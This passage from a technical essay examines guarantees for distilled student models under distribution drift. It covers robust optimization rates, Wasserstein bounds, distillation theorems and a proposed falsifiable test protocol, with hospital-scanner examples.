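Larger sets also require more training data. Duchi and Namkoong study functions f that grow like t^k, where a smaller k gives a larger set. They measure how far a trained model's worst-case loss is above the lowest possible worst-case loss. Cutting this excess to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data with k = 2, about 1,000 times as much with k = 1.5, and about 100,000 times as much with k = 1.25. They also prove that, in general, no training method can improve much on these rates.

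Average performance can suffer as well. In a simulation with 100 training examples, the most robust setting did worst without drift and best under large drift. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that robust training may not beat ordinary training when the actual drift isn't the worst in the set. They leave how to choose f and ρ as an open question but suggest two rules of thumb. One is to split the data into five groups by outcome, hold out part of each, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst group. The other is to tune on a small sample from a subpopulation known to be difficult.

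Unlike these divergence balls, a Wasserstein ball includes inputs that are missing from the transfer data if they are close to inputs that are present, because it limits how far inputs move on average. Suppose the average gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities is 0.02 on matched inputs and grows by at most 0.5 for each unit an input moves. With a radius of 0.1, the average gap in deployment is then at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07.

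Both of those assumptions are hard to satisfy. A network's answer can change sharply after a tiny change to an image, which makes the growth rate enormous and the limit too loose to be useful. Measuring distance in raw pixels is also a problem, because brightening a whole slide counts as a large change even though every cell's label stays the same, while changing the few pixels that distinguish a dividing cell from a look-alike counts as a small one.

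Most published methods for choosing a radius address sampling error, not drift. A sample never quite matches the distribution it came from, so statisticians choose a ball large enough to contain that distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that formulas based on concentration inequalities can be too conservative, and that methods using resampling or validation data adapt better. Such a ball can shrink as the sample grows, but collecting more transfer data doesn't reduce drift, so a model trained with one of these radii may have little protection against it. For drift, Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed.

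### Theory for distillation under drift

Little theory covers distillation and drift together. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) bounds the gap between a student's loss on its training data and on new data, using the teacher's own gap and how far the student's training departs from the teacher's. The bound is useful when the new data match the training distribution, but it doesn't limit the loss after drift. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) connects the two subjects in a regression model, where learning from a teacher with the wrong weights is equivalent to learning under a shift in the inputs' covariance. An engineer therefore might not be able to tell from a high loss alone whether the teacher or the drift caused it.

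Popp and colleagues support their method, ConfiG, with a theorem. ConfiG uses an image generator to alter training photographs until the teacher assigns high confidence to a chosen class and the student does not, then adds the altered photographs to the transfer data. It raised the student's worst-group accuracy from 13.0% to 39.5% on the bird pictures and from 53.4% to 88.2% on a set of celebrity faces.

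The theorem shows that, for a fixed student, adding such images reduces the gap between the student's test loss and its training loss. Suppose the training loss is 0.2 and the test loss is 2.0. If half the training images are now generated ones with a loss of 2.2, the training loss rises to 1.2 and the gap falls from 1.8 to 0.8, while the test loss is still 2.0. The training loss now better reflects the test loss, and further training may then reduce the test loss, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will. The theorem also requires the teacher's predictions to be close to the true probabilities on every training, test and generated image. Popp and colleagues say that estimating the theorem's constants isn't feasible in practice.

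Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, come closer to a guarantee for language models. In their setting, a checker can score answers to one set of questions (the source) but not to the questions the student will face (the target). Their algorithm uses the scores to correct the teacher on source questions and trains the student to match the corrected teacher on target questions. After T rounds,

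expected shortfall from the best student of its type ≤ K / (T + 1)^(1/4) + 2λHδ

K is a constant, λ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and H is the maximum answer length in tokens. δ is the corrected teacher's largest error in the log-probability of any token on target questions.

Halving the first term takes about 16 times as many rounds, and the second term doesn't shrink with more rounds. If λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the second term is 0.1 for answers of 10 tokens and 1 for answers of 100. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is almost useless for the longer answers.

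This bound doesn't need a limit on how much more common an input becomes. Instead, it requires the correction learned from source questions to be right for target questions too. This assumption is plausible in arithmetic, where the same rules decide whether any answer is correct, but much less plausible for advice or essays. The proof also covers only simple models with fixed features, and Hu and colleagues leave tests on real language models to future work.

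They also prove that copying an uncorrected teacher can leave the student with an error that more training data wouldn't remove. In their example, the teacher favors the right answer on seven of eight yes-or-no questions, but the student is too simple to tell some of the questions apart. The student that copies the teacher gives the right answer an average probability of 51.9%, slightly below the 53.1% that the best possible student gives it.

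### What an engineer would have to state

A usable guarantee for a distilled student needs five things:

1. A set of drifts, in terms an operator can check.
2. A limit on the teacher's error throughout that set.
3. A limit on the disagreement between student and teacher throughout that set.
4. A rule for inputs outside the set, either to abstain or to report a confidence that stays calibrated there.
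5. A test whose result could prove the claim false.

Suppose a hospital uses four scanners in changing proportions. For each scanner, pathologists label 400 cells, and the teacher gets 24 wrong. The engineer also runs the teacher and student on 4,000 unlabeled cells per scanner, and they disagree on 160. On each scanner, the teacher's error rate is then at most about 10% and the disagreement rate at most about 5%, with 95% confidence that all eight limits hold at once. The student's error rate is therefore at most the sum of the two limits, about 15%, on any mixture of the four scanners, provided that each scanner keeps producing the same kind of image.

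The engineer could also measure the student's error directly on the labeled cells, which would probably give a tighter limit. But the figure for the teacher remains valid when the engineer retrains the student, so checking each new version requires only unlabeled cells.

Some earlier methods provide part of this guarantee. The theorem in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* covers mixtures of classes, but only for a student that could copy its teacher exactly. Speculative decoding eliminates disagreement with the teacher under any drift, so the engineer only has to limit the teacher's error.

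The fourth requirement is easy to meet when outside information identifies the unfamiliar inputs. If image files record the scanner, software can send cell images from a fifth scanner to a pathologist. A new accent or kind of request has no such tag, so the system needs a detector. That detector can also fail under drift, and the student's own confidence has proved unreliable for this purpose. Engineers should therefore test the abstention rule as carefully as they test the student.

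### A test that could refute the claim

A fair test begins with at least three domains, such as scanners, accents or drawing styles. The researcher sets one aside, as Zhang and colleagues did in ShiftKD, and doesn't use it for training, tuning or choosing a cutoff. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Train two teachers separately and distill one student from each. Train a third student of the same design on labels alone, with the same starting weights, data and number of steps.
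2. Choose every student's decision cutoff on the training domains. Write down the cutoffs, the claimed limits and the abstention rule.
3. Open the held-out domain and measure each model's error, each student's disagreement with both teachers, calibration, and the share of inputs on which it abstains. Take the same measurements on matched data.
4. Repeat with each domain held out in turn, and with several random starts.

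Comparing the distilled student with an undistilled one shows whether the teacher helped at all. In the study by Popp and colleagues, a model trained on labels was 57.8% accurate on the worst group of faces, and the student distilled without generated images was 53.4% accurate. Results varied by several points between runs, so this isn't a clear loss, but they give no sign that a robust teacher protected that group by itself. Comparing the student with a second teacher shows whether it has learned anything particular to its own teacher. Keeping the cutoff fixed exposes failures like those of the pathology students on new scanners.

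A test has to use the inputs that the claim covers. A guarantee for mixtures of four named scanners doesn't cover a fifth, so the student's errors on a fifth can't refute it. Testing the guarantee requires new images from the four scanners, preferably from later months. Images from the held-out fifth scanner test the abstention rule instead.

To show that the student works on new scanners in general, the number of scanners tested matters more than the number of cells. Suppose a student passes on three held-out scanners, randomly sampled from those in use. The researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 63% of scanners. To bring that limit below 10%, the student would have to pass on 29 scanners without a failure. Most image studies of drift have used three to six domains, so even perfect results would be weak evidence about performance on a new domain.

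### Whether real drift stays inside the set

Real drift rarely fits these sets. A new scanner can arrive together with a new group of patients and a new staining procedure. Deployment inputs also aren't selected to make the student fail, so a worst-case guarantee may be far too cautious for the drift that occurs. A critic could reasonably object that the engineer makes sacrifices to guard against drifts that never happen and is still unprotected when real drift arrives.

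The objection is fair when someone has picked a radius for mathematical convenience. But past shifts can provide some basis for choosing a set. If no type of request has more than quadrupled its share in any month of the past two years, a limit of C = 10 leaves some room for larger shifts. Under that limit, a matched disagreement of 0.5% means at most 5% disagreement in use.

A stated set also lets the operator notice when the guarantee no longer applies, which a benchmark score alone does not. The operator can count how many cells come from each scanner with almost no effort, and can run the teacher on a sample of traffic to see whether its disagreement with the student has passed the limit. Neither check would reveal a rise in the teacher's error, so the hospital's pathologists would still have to label some new cells from time to time.
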